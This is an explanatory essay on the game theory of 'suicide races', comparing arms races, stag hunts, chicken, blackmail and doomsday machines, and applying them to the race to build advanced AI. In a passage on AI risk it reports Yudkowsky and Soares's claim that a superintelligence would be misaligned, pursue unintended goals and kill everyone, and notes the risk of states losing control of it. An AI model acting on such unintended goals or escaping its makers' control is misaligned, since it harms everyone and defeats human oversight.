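# Suicide races: games in which anyone who builds destroys everyone's payoff

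## Background: an arms race as a game

A suicide race is a game in which each player may build something, and if any one of them builds it, all of them lose everything. Economists and political scientists use "game" to mean a situation in which how well each party does depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The suicide race is related to the better-known arms race, in which a player who declines to build may lose to one who builds. People in an arms race defend their haste by pointing to a rival who will not wait. The question here is whether a rival's building is still a reason to build when the thing built would destroy its maker along with everyone else.

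In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) compared the two games. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, was responding to people who shared her worry that AI might wipe out humanity. Many of them had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. A common reason was that careful people would slow down and careless people would not, so the careless would win an arms race. Grace asked whether anyone had checked that the situation was an arms race, and she checked it herself by writing down the payoffs.

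### Ten units at stake

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. In the games that follow, each player chooses either to build or to pass.

Grace's arms race has two players, each of whom owns ten units of stuff. Each player either builds weapons, which uses up one unit, or passes. A player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other has. If both pass, each keeps their ten units and gets a payoff of 0. If both build, each has used up one unit and neither has more weapons, so each gets −1. If only one builds, that player uses up one unit and takes ten, for a payoff of 9, and the other gets −10. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the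 row.

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

The row player must choose without knowing what the rival will do. If the rival passes, building brings 9 and passing brings 0. If the rival builds, building brings −1 and passing brings −10. Building is better by nine units either way, so the row player doesn't need to guess. Passing is strictly dominated here, meaning that it is worse than some other choice whatever the other players do. A choice is weakly dominated if it is never better than some other choice and is sometimes worse. For example, refusing free fire insurance is weakly dominated, because a householder who refuses is worse off if the house burns down and no better off if it doesn't.

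Players who are unsure what their rival will do can compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the row player gives the rival a 30 per cent chance of building. The expected payoff is then 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 9 = 6 for building and 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3 for passing. The gap is nine again, and it would be nine at any other probability. Because building strictly dominates passing in this way, better intelligence about the rival's plans would not help the row player choose.

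The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both build and each ends with −1. Both would have preferred that both pass, but that outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both pass, either player can go from 0 to 9 by building instead. If only one builds, the player who passed can go from −10 to −1 by building too. Mutual building is the only equilibrium, since a player who stops building alone drops from −1 to −10. A game in which building is best whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both pass, is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better to testify against the other. Writing for Time in 2023, Grace described the same situation as two sides spending money on weapons without either gaining ground, though whichever side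 stops spending loses.

Building dominates whenever the prize exceeds the cost, whatever the particular numbers. Let *c* be the cost of building and *w* the prize, which a lone builder takes from the rival. If the rival passes, building beats passing by *w* − *c*. If the rival builds, a player loses *c* by building and *w* by passing, so building is again better by *w* − *c*. Because one player's prize is the other's loss, raising *w* increases the temptation to build and the fear of passing by the same amount.

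Grace notes that this result depends on there being a single round, and on a player's choice carrying no information about what the other will choose. She thinks of a real arms race as many such rounds in a row, and repetition can change the result. Suppose that each round starts afresh with ten units apiece, and that each player passes until the other builds, then builds in every later round. A player who builds first gains 9 at once and then gets −1 in every later round, instead of the 0 from continued passing. If *r* is the probability that another round follows each one, the expected later losses are *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …, or *r*/(1 − *r*), which reaches 9 when *r* is 0.9. So two patient players can keep passing out of self-interest if the game is at least 90 per cent likely to continue after each round, which requires the rival to survive.

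Whether a real contest has these payoffs is a separate question from whether the people in it are hurrying. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares confusing the two to a room of chess champions playing hard at chess in a tournament where all the prizes go to winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but for anyone who wants a prize, it isn't a chess tournament. Grace grants that many groups are trying to build AI as fast as they can, but it doesn't follow that speed is in their interest. The distinction matters because people use "we have to win the race" to justify imposing large risks on others, and to justify not talking to rivals who supposedly have every incentive to keep going. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

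### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

In Grace's table a lone builder gets rich, so even a player with nothing to fear would build. Robert Jervis (1978), a scholar of international politics, offered an account of arms races that leaves out greed. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he asked how states could end up arming against each other even if all of them would be content to leave things as they are. He took his model from Rousseau. Several men can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and then they all eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing.

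Every hunter ranks the four outcomes the same way. The best is that everyone hunts the stag, the second is to chase a rabbit while the others keep hunting the stag, the third is that everyone chases rabbits, and the worst is to keep hunting the stag while someone else chases a rabbit. Jervis lists the equivalents for states in the same order: mutual disarmament, being armed while others are not, an arms competition with a high risk of war, and being disarmed while others are armed.

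He ranks these outcomes without assigning them numbers. Numbers that fit his ranking and stay close to Grace's scale might be as follows. A state that builds loses 1, and if both build, each loses another 1 from the tension between them. A state that passes while its neighbour builds loses 10. The neighbour gains nothing from that loss, because it wanted only safety.

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
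|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −10 | −2, −2 |

Neither choice dominates in this table, because each player does better by matching the other. Passing is better if the rival passes (0 against −1), and building is better if the rival builds (−2 against −10). Both passing and both building are therefore Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the first. A game with these features is called a stag hunt.

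Two such players may fail to settle on passing, because each is unsure what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival builds. Passing is then worth −10*q* and building is worth −1 − *q*, so building is better whenever *q* is above 1/9. A state that is 80 per cent sure its neighbour will pass therefore does better to build, even though it wants nothing from its neighbour and would much prefer that nobody armed. Of two equilibria in a symmetric two-player game, game theorists call risk-dominant the one whose choice is better for a player who thinks the other equally likely to build or pass. At even odds passing is worth −5 here and building −1.5, so mutual building is risk-dominant, even though it leaves both players worse off than mutual passing would.

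Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might suspect another of giving up his own first choice. The other hunter may not understand the situation, may act on impulse when he sees a rabbit, or may doubt a third hunter. Voicing these suspicions makes matters worse, because a hunter who hears that the others distrust him has more reason to expect them to abandon the hunt, and so more reason to abandon it himself.

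States also face problems that the hunters do not. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that is satisfied today may not be satisfied in ten years. States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy big enough to do that could also threaten German trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reappraisal of his article, uses his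 term "spiral model" for the process by which states that want only security can drive each other into competition.

Jervis thought the fear of being caught disarmed was the main driver of the dilemma, and the arithmetic above supports this. If a state that passes against a builder loses 3 instead of 10, passing is the better choice as long as the rival is more likely to pass than to build. Jervis illustrates the point by contrasting Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait to see what a troublemaker intended. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs before trouble started, which would not have reassured them.

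Jervis used both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to describe arms races, and distinguished them by motive. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players have offensive as well as defensive reasons to build. In the tables, the games differ in whether a player prefers to build alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or prefers that both pass, as in a stag hunt. An outsider who sees two states arming cannot tell from that alone which game they are in, and each state may not know which outcome the other prefers.

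Planners may not even consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. Nicholson concluded in favour of the railway. As Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Without considering that case, one cannot know whether the railway race was worth avoiding by agreement, or whether such an agreement would have held without enforcement.

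The same weapon can figure in both games. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, treats building nuclear weapons and using them as separate games. For building, it supposes a cost of 1 and a prize of 2 for whoever gets ahead, which makes a prisoner's dilemma because the prize exceeds the cost. For firing, it supposes that each side can retaliate after an attack, though less effectively than if it had struck first. A side that strikes a peaceful rival gets −2 because of the retaliation, but would get 0 by holding back. If the rival strikes, a side gets −4 by striking too and −5 by holding back. These payoffs make a stag hunt, in which each side refrains as long as it trusts the other to refrain.

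Jervis also describes chicken, which is easy to confuse with a suicide race. In chicken, each player would like to exploit the other, but mutual building is the worst outcome for both, worse even than being disarmed while the rival builds. Changing the −1s in Grace's table to −20s would produce this game. A player who is sure that the rival will build should then pass and accept the loss of ten, so each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Ruin in chicken requires both players to build, and a lone builder still gains nine units, whereas a lone builder in a suicide race ruins everyone, including itself.

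### Two uses of a phrase

"Suicide race" has been used both as the name of a payoff table and as an accusation. In December 2022, Grace changed one rule of her arms race game, so that any building destroys everything both players own, and called the result a suicide race. She meant it as a comparison and did not claim that the world was in that game. She immediately followed it with a milder version for readers who thought the builders had a fair chance of getting AI right.

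Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the phrase to describe real AI development. In April 2023, he told Lex Fridman (2023), in the podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, that rushing to build AI systems that are not fully safe is a suicide race and not an arms race. He made the argument more fully in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), which attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' supply, and scale up its AI quickly enough to gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one. Tegmark replied that China would almost certainly race in response and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning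 AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he repeated the charge in public that November.

Tegmark's definition is similar to Grace's but not identical. He calls a race an arms race if the winner ends up better off than the loser, and a suicide race if both parties lose massively once either one crosses the finish line. His definition of an arms race is looser than Grace's. It also covers a stag hunt, because a lone builder ends up better off than the other player there as well as in Grace's arms race, and it leaves open whether the winner gains anything compared with a world in which nobody raced. His definition of a suicide race puts the disaster at the finish line, whereas building in Grace's game is a single act with no stages. Under his definition, a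 country could race for years without doing fatal harm, as long as it stopped before the finish line.

Other writers classify the contest over AI as one of the older games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The philosophy teacher's essay quotes a well-known 2024 passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner with much the same logic. He argues that once both governments grasp what is at stake, the incentive to break out of any agreement and reach superintelligence first will be too strong for arms control to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They conclude that these assumptions, which might seem to favour racing,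 make the race itself extremely dangerous, partly because a state could lose control of what it built.

How much this matters depends on how bad the worst case is and how likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the starkest view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Good Morning America covered in *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive work. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, and would kill every person on Earth. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes them as saying the builder may be "any company or group, anywhere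 on the planet". Their own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly writes of superintelligence developed "by any nation or group". The claim depends on the methods used and applies regardless of the builder's identity, nationality or intentions.

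## The suicide race: why building is a dominated choice

Grace's suicide race has the same stakes and building cost as her arms race, but if anyone builds, both players lose their ten units, and a builder also loses the unit spent on building.

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **Build** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

If the rival passes, the row player gets 0 by passing and −11 by building. If the rival builds, the row player gets −10 by passing and −11 by building. Building is worse by 11 units in the first case and by 1 in the second, so it is strictly dominated, just as passing was in the arms race. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both players pass, and this is the only equilibrium.

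Here are one player's payoffs in the two games:

| | Arms race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pass** | 0 | 0 |
| **You pass, rival builds** | −10 | −10 |
| **You build, rival passes** | 9 | −11 |
| **Both build** | −1 | −11 |

The two games differ only in the payoffs for building. A player who passes while the rival builds loses ten units in either game, whether the rival takes or destroys them. A lone builder's payoff is twenty units lower in the suicide race, because the builder loses its own ten units and doesn't collect the rival's ten. When both build, each player's payoff is ten units lower.

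Both changes are needed to make passing the best choice whatever the rival does. If a lone builder destroyed everything but two builders kept each other in check and ended at −1 each, a player who expected the rival to build would build too, and the game would be a stag hunt. If two builders destroyed everything but a lone builder still got 9, the game would be chicken.

The same comparison works for any numbers. Let *D* be each player's loss from doom, with *c* again the cost of building. Building is worse than passing by *D* + *c* if the rival passes, and by *c* if the rival builds. Neither difference depends on the prize *w*, because if anyone builds, nobody is left to collect it. In the arms race, by contrast, raising the prize from 10 units to 1,000 raises the advantage of building from 9 to 999. A larger prize is therefore no reason to build in a suicide race, though people often give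 the size of the stakes as the reason to hurry.

The row player does not need to trust the rival either. In the stag hunt with Jervis's ranking, a state did better to arm if it thought the chance of its neighbour arming was above one in nine. Here, if *q* is the probability that the rival builds, passing is worth −10*q* and building is worth −11, so passing is better even if the rival is certain to build. A treaty would require only what each player would do anyway, and inspectors would find no cheating, because any player who built would make itself worse off.

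Grace compares this kind of restraint to the worldwide practice of not eating sand, which nobody negotiated and nobody polices. Almost nobody wants to eat sand, and people only have to stay informed enough to know that they don't. She argues that if AI is bad on balance for any individual who builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of what people usually expect from international agreements. She adds that one would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

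That exception matters more for building than for eating sand, because someone who eats sand harms only themselves, while someone who builds by mistake also kills the players who understood the game. Passing is the best choice whatever anyone else believes, but it doesn't protect a player from others who build. Everyone survives only if every player able to build has these payoffs and sees them correctly. Any enforcement would be aimed at players who are mistaken or want something unusual, since the others have no reason to build.

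### If building costs nothing

If the rival builds, passing leaves the player only one unit better off than building, because the ten units from doom are lost either way. A player who is certain that the rival will build therefore expects to die regardless, and is choosing only whether to keep that one unit.

The one unit spent on building adds to a player's losses only if doom would not have taken it anyway. Each player owns ten units, so a builder who spends one has nine left for doom to destroy and loses ten in all, the same as a player who passed. Grace's count of eleven makes sense if the cost is something like effort, or a pleasure the player could have had before the end. Money that would have stayed in the bank until the last day doesn't count, so a government that expects doom as soon as anyone builds saves nothing it can use by cancelling its own project the night before.

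With the cost removed, the game looks like this:

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| **Build** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Building is now only weakly dominated. It is ten units worse than passing if the rival passes, and equally good if the rival builds. Both players passing is still an equilibrium, but so is both building, because a player who switches to passing still gets −10. One player building alone is not an equilibrium, because that player would gain ten units by passing.

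With more players, there are many more equilibria of this kind. With three players, five of the eight possible combinations of building and passing are equilibria. The one in which everybody passes is an equilibrium. The three in which exactly one player builds are not, since the lone builder would rather stop. The four in which at least two players build are all equilibria, because no single player can prevent doom and so nobody gains by switching.

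In general, *N* players who don't choose at random have 2ᴺ combinations of choices. All of these are equilibria except the *N* with a lone builder, which leaves 2ᴺ − *N*. For ten players there are 1,014 equilibria, and everyone dies in 1,013 of them. This shows that the definition of a Nash equilibrium does very little to rule out doom when building is free, though it doesn't mean that doom is likely. If building has even a small cost, all 1,013 disappear, because every builder in them would save that cost by passing.

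Some people say that if the others are going to build anyway, it makes no difference whether we do. This matches the equilibria with builders, and it is correct in the costless game. But it gives a player no reason to build. A player who is completely certain that somebody else will build is indifferent between building and passing, and without that certainty the indifference disappears.

In 1975, the German economist Reinhard Selten published a test that rules out equilibria resting on this sort of certainty. He supposed that players' hands might tremble, so that someone who means to do one thing occasionally does another. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's choice is still a best response when the others have some small chance of making such a mistake, however small that chance becomes.

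If two players both intend to build at no cost, the test gives the rival a small chance, say one in a thousand, of passing by mistake. The row player gets −10 for certain by building. If the row player passes, there is one chance in a thousand that nobody builds, so the expected payoff is 0.999 × (−10) = −9.99. Passing is better by 0.01, and it remains better however small the chance of a mistake, so mutual building fails the test. Mutual passing survives because, if the rival intends to pass but has one chance in a thousand of building by mistake, passing is worth −0.01 and building is still worth −10.

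The result is the same with more players. Suppose that in a three-player game the two others intend to build, but each has a one in a hundred chance of passing by mistake. Both will then pass one time in ten thousand. When they do, the third player's choice decides whether everyone lives, so passing is worth a thousandth of a unit more than building. With any number of builders, there is some chance that all the others will pass by mistake at once, so every one of the 1,013 equilibria with builders fails.

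Selten's test shows that a careful player with nothing to gain from building would choose not to build, but that player's reason is slight. When the advantage of not building is only a thousandth of a unit, someone who mildly enjoys building will build.

### If the builder gains something first

Builders may well gain something before the destruction, such as an income, a reputation or some years of absorbing work. Grace allows for this when she discusses why people might knowingly build dangerous AI. She writes that the costs might not arrive for a while, and that the people deciding might care a great deal about a shot at scientific success compared with a chunk of the future.

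Suppose that building gives the builder a net gain of one unit before doom arrives. Doom is still certain if anyone builds.

| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −9 |
| **Build** | −9, −10 | −9, −9 |

Passing is still much better if the rival passes, at 0 against −9. But if the rival builds, building is now better, at −9 against −10, because the player dies either way and building brings the salary. It is therefore a strict equilibrium for both to build, meaning that a player who switches alone ends up worse off. Selten's test does not remove this equilibrium. If the rival has one chance in a thousand of passing by mistake, passing is worth −9.99 and building is worth −9.

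So a player can have a reason to follow a rival into building even when doom is certain. The gain is only one unit, and it has nothing to do with winning. Both players would gladly give it up to return to mutual passing, where each is nine units better off. The game is now a stag hunt, but building is the better choice only if a player is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will build.

Unlike in the costless game, adding players does not create more equilibria. If two of ten players are building, doom is coming whatever the other eight do, and each of them gains the extra unit by building, so they build too. The only two equilibria are all ten passing and all ten building.

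The builder's private net cost determines which version of the game applies. It is what the builder gives up by building minus what the builder gains from it, counting only what happens before doom. When doom is certain, the sign of this cost determines whether building is dominated.

| Private net cost of building | Status of building | Equilibria with *N* players |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Strictly dominated | All pass |
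| **Zero** | Weakly dominated | All pass, or any combination with two or more builders |
| **Negative, with a gain smaller than *D*** | Not dominated | All pass, or all build |

If the private gain were larger than *D*, a player would build even with no rivals and even if doom were certain. Such a player would have to prefer a brief triumph to everything that would otherwise have followed it. Such people may exist, but explaining their choice doesn't require a theory of races, because they would build without any competition.

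Whether building is dominated depends on who is choosing. A government that funds a project from taxes bears a cost, while an engineer on the same project draws a salary and may love the work. A person's private gain from building depends on what they would do instead. An engineer who could earn as much and have as much fun designing medical equipment gains nothing privately from building, however high the pay. A company founder who would otherwise be unknown may gain a lot. Building can therefore be strictly dominated for a country but not for the people in it who build.

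It also follows that a small fine can be enough to deter building. If the private gain from building is one unit, a fine of slightly more than one unit makes the net cost positive again, and building becomes strictly dominated for everyone who faces the fine. In the suicide race the fine has to outweigh only the salary and the fame, whereas in Grace's arms race it would have to exceed nine units to outweigh the prize. The fine must be imposed before doom, because one imposed afterwards deters nobody.

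### Building as a threat

A player who would never build for its own sake might still threaten to build unless paid. If the threat worked, the player would collect the money and never have to build. To determine whether it can work, we need to analyze games in which one player moves after seeing what the other did.

Economics students meet it as the grenade game. In the version that Gärtner (2021), in *Dynamic Games, Complete Information*, took from a textbook for his students at the University of St. Gallen, one player decides whether to hand over some money. The other sees what happened and then decides whether to set off a grenade that would kill them both. Both players rank the explosion below everything else, and Gärtner gives it a payoff of minus infinity. (He suggests that readers who find this too violent think of a rather nasty stink bomb.)

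A plan for the player with the grenade has to cover both cases, being paid and not being paid. There are four such plans: never explode it, always explode it, explode it only if not paid, and explode it only if paid. Checking each of them against paying and not paying turns up three Nash equilibria:

- The first player keeps the money, and the other plans never to explode the grenade.
- The first player pays, and the other plans to explode the grenade only if not paid.
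- The first player keeps the money, and the other plans to explode the grenade only if paid.

Successful blackmail is a Nash equilibrium. If the blackmailer plans to explode the grenade unless paid, the first player does best to pay. If the first player pays, the blackmailer gets the money without exploding the grenade, and so can't gain by changing the plan. Planning to kill everyone doesn't lower the blackmailer's payoff, because the blackmailer never has to carry out the plan.

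But suppose that the first player refuses. The blackmailer must then either go home with nothing or die, and will go home. The first player can work this out in advance and so should refuse. Selten captured this reasoning in the idea of subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, describes it as a refinement of Nash equilibrium that takes account of the order of moves. Only one of the three equilibria is subgame perfect, the one in which the grenade's owner never plans to use it. As Gärtner points out, subgame perfection also eliminates the plan to explode the grenade only if paid, which is hardly a threat, just a bad plan that nobody ever has to act on.

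The suicide race works the same way. Suppose one player threatens to build unless the other hands over one unit. If the other refuses, the threatener gets 0 by passing and −11 by building, so they pass. A private gain of one unit makes building worth −9, still far below 0. So a gain large enough to make mutual building an equilibrium is far too small to make the threat credible, because a player whose rival builds has already lost the ten units, while a threatener would lose them only by building.

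Ordinary blackmailers have ways around this problem. Rasmusen's example is the nuisance suit, a lawsuit without merit brought in the hope of a settlement. A plaintiff can make the threat of a trial credible by paying the lawyers early, which leaves less to lose by going to court. That would not help here, because a player who had already spent the unit needed to build would still face −10 for carrying out the threat and 0 for dropping it.

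All of this assumes that each player knows what the other wants. Gärtner remarks that the grenade example dates from a time when it was perhaps more common for terrorists not to want to die. Suppose a victim who isn't sure whether a threat is genuine loses one unit by paying, and by refusing loses ten if the threat is genuine and nothing otherwise. The victim should then pay if the chance that the threat is genuine seems higher than one in ten. A sane blackmailer therefore has a motive to seem mad, which gives the victim a reason to doubt that a blackmailer who seems mad really is.

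### Doomsday machines

One way to make a threat credible is to give up beforehand the choice of whether to carry it out. Collins's *Game theory exercises* includes a problem about the device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off automatically after any nuclear strike and cannot be switched off. In the game of chicken between the Soviet Union and the United States, the device works as a commitment because it removes the option of backing down after an attack, so an attacker can no longer count on the victim to prefer survival to revenge.

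The idea came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine's reprint of a passage from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a hypothetical device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and do nothing except destroy all human life. It would be buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the United States. The computer would trigger it if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack. The Soviet leader would know that ordering an attack meant killing his own population, and nobody in Washington would need the courage to retaliate.

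Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences with what he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing everything it must not do, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world at the first violation. Americans could then stop worrying about defence. But the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine. The first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other to build a doomsday machine, and the two sides would race to publish first.

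A commitment of this kind therefore works for at most one player. If a lone threatener can no longer back down, the victim gives in, because only the victim can then keep everyone alive. Once two threateners have committed themselves to conflicting demands, nobody can prevent the destruction.

The victim also has to know about the commitment. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, recalled in a book excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, that the Soviet leader in the film installed his machine before telling the world about it. An American commander then ordered an attack without the president's authority, and a single bomb was enough to set the machine off. The machine deterred nobody because it was secret, but it would still go off automatically. Announcing it might not have helped much, since the Soviets would have been trying to deter someone other than the commander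 who ordered the attack.

Kahn did not want anyone to build such a machine. He thought it would maximise the chance that deterrence worked, but that if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people too automatically. Human control would not have satisfied him, because he doubted that any alliance would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case some colonel drew up a formal requirement for it, and was surprised to find that practically everyone rejected it. According to a Hudson Institute paper on his work, Kahn held that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A suicidal threat cannot be both inexorable and controllable, because the victim knows that an owner who can call it off will do so.

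In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) looked for something between a bluff and a doomsday machine. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more convincing, and it doesn't require a decision to drown anyone. But the danger has to be real, because merely saying that one might tip the boat over is no better than saying that one will.

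Schelling thought the uncertainty had to come from something outside the threatener's control. A threatener who says "I may act or I may not, as I choose" admits to still having the choice, and the other side can guess how they will use it. Saying "I may not be able to stop this" avoids that admission. He thought this was often true of governments in a crisis, because they act on false alarms, misread each other, and make decisions that depend on who happens to be in the room. He defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope where a person may slip in spite of every effort and drag down anyone roped to them, rather than as a cliff edge where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

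His example of a driver and an armed hitchhiker shows why the slope matters. The driver wants the hitchhiker to throw his gun out of the window, and presses the accelerator to the floor until he does. This can work because driving fast is dangerous but not certain to kill them, so the driver can bear the risk until the hitchhiker understands and complies. If the car were instead perfectly safe at every speed below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no speed that was dangerous without being fatal, and the hitchhiker, knowing this, could ignore him. A suicide race is like the second car, because a threatener has no option between passing, which is safe, and building, which is fatal. Building would irreversibly start a certain disaster that the threatener will share, which Schelling says "is no good".

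A player who wants to use building as a threat would have to create a risk of it that grows over time. Schelling imagined a little black box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and with some known probability sets off total war. Its owner cannot stop it, and it runs until the other side complies. A player in a suicide race could use a similar box that triggers building. Suppose that the demand is worth one unit, each player loses ten if doom occurs, and the victim needs three days to comply. With a 1 per cent chance of doom each day, both players run a risk of about 3 per cent over the three days, and the threat is worth about 0.67 units to the threatener on average. The victim does better to comply at once, since the chance of doom reaches about 50 per cent after 69 days of refusing. With a 5 per cent chance each day, the risk over three days is about 14 per cent, and the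 threatener loses more than half a unit on average even though the victim complies. The daily risk has to be small because the threatener is also exposed to it from the moment the threat is made.

The box must also be beyond its owner's control. A victim who suspects that the owner can switch it off may wait to see who gives in first, and the wheel keeps spinning while they wait. Schelling observed that a more automatic mechanism may be less risky because it gives the enemy less reason to test the owner's intentions. Kahn had rejected the Doomsday Machine because no human could stop it.

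## When doom is probable but not certain

Grace says few people are pessimistic enough to believe they are in a suicide race. For everyone else, she describes a game she calls the safety-or-suicide race. If anyone builds, doom may follow, in which case both players lose their ten units. If doom does not follow, they are back in the arms race.

She sets *p*, the probability of doom if anyone builds, at 50 per cent. A lone builder spends one unit and has an even chance of losing or gaining ten, for an average payoff of −1. A player who passes while the rival builds loses ten units whether or not doom comes. If both build, each spends one unit and has an even chance of losing ten more, for an average payoff of −6.

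| | Rival passes | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Passing is better by one unit if the rival passes, and building is better by four if the rival builds, so the game is a stag hunt. Jervis's states were in a stag hunt because they wanted nothing from each other. Here each player wants the other's ten units, but the risk of doom makes building alone slightly worse than passing.

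When the rival builds, building has a higher expected payoff than passing only because of the cases in which everyone survives. In those cases, a player who passed loses ten units to the rival, while a player who also built loses only the one unit spent on building, a difference of nine. If doom comes, the builder is one unit worse off than the passer. Doom and survival are equally likely, so the expected advantage of building is half of nine minus half of one, or four units.

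Grace adds that the game turns back into the arms race when the odds of doom are very low, and into the suicide race when they are very high. She does not calculate the odds at which it changes, and she warns that her numbers are made up. For instance, human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Replacing her numbers with variables lets us see which of them matter to which decision.

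### Starting a race and following a rival into one

With *c* again the cost of building, *D* the loss from doom and *w* the prize, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Both pass** | 0 |
| **You pass, rival builds** | −*pD* − (1 − *p*)*w* |
| **You build, rival passes** | −*c* − *pD* + (1 − *p*)*w* |
| **Both build** | −*c* − *pD* |

Suppose first that the rival passes. Building is better if (1 − *p*)*w*, the expected prize, exceeds *c* + *pD*, the cost of building plus the expected loss from doom. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *w* − *c* > *p*(*w* + *D*), so a player builds against a passer only if

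*p* < (*w* − *c*)/(*w* + *D*).

This can be called the starting threshold, because it tells a player whether to build when nobody else is building.

If the rival builds, the player faces the expected loss *pD* with either choice, so it drops out of the comparison. Building saves the player from losing *w* in the cases where everyone survives, and it costs *c*. It is better if (1 − *p*)*w* > *c*, which means

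*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

This is the following threshold. With Grace's numbers (*w* and *D* both 10, and *c* equal to 1), the starting threshold is 9/20, or 0.45, and the following threshold is 0.9. One probability from each range shows how the game changes:

| *p* | You build alone | Both build | You pass alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 5 | −3 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **0.5** | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt |
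| **0.95** | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Suicide race |

When the probability of doom is 0.95, the incentives are still those of the suicide race, because passing is better whatever the rival does. At 0.2, both players build even though each would be three units better off if neither did, compared with one unit in the original arms race.

The stag hunt always lies between the other two games. The threshold for following a rival into a race can also be written as (*w* − *c*)/*w*, which has the same numerator as the threshold for starting one but a smaller denominator, so it is higher. As the probability of doom rises, players therefore lose their reason to start a race before they lose their reason to follow.

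The worse doom is, the further apart the thresholds are. If *D* is 100 instead of 10, the starting threshold falls from 0.45 to 9/110, or about 0.08. If *D* is 1,000, it falls below 0.01. The following threshold stays at 0.9. The size of *D* therefore affects whether mutual passing is stable, but not whether mutual building is. Persuading two governments that extinction is a hundred times worse than they had supposed may give each a good reason not to go first, but it gives neither a new reason to stop if the other is already building. This holds only if a second builder adds no risk.

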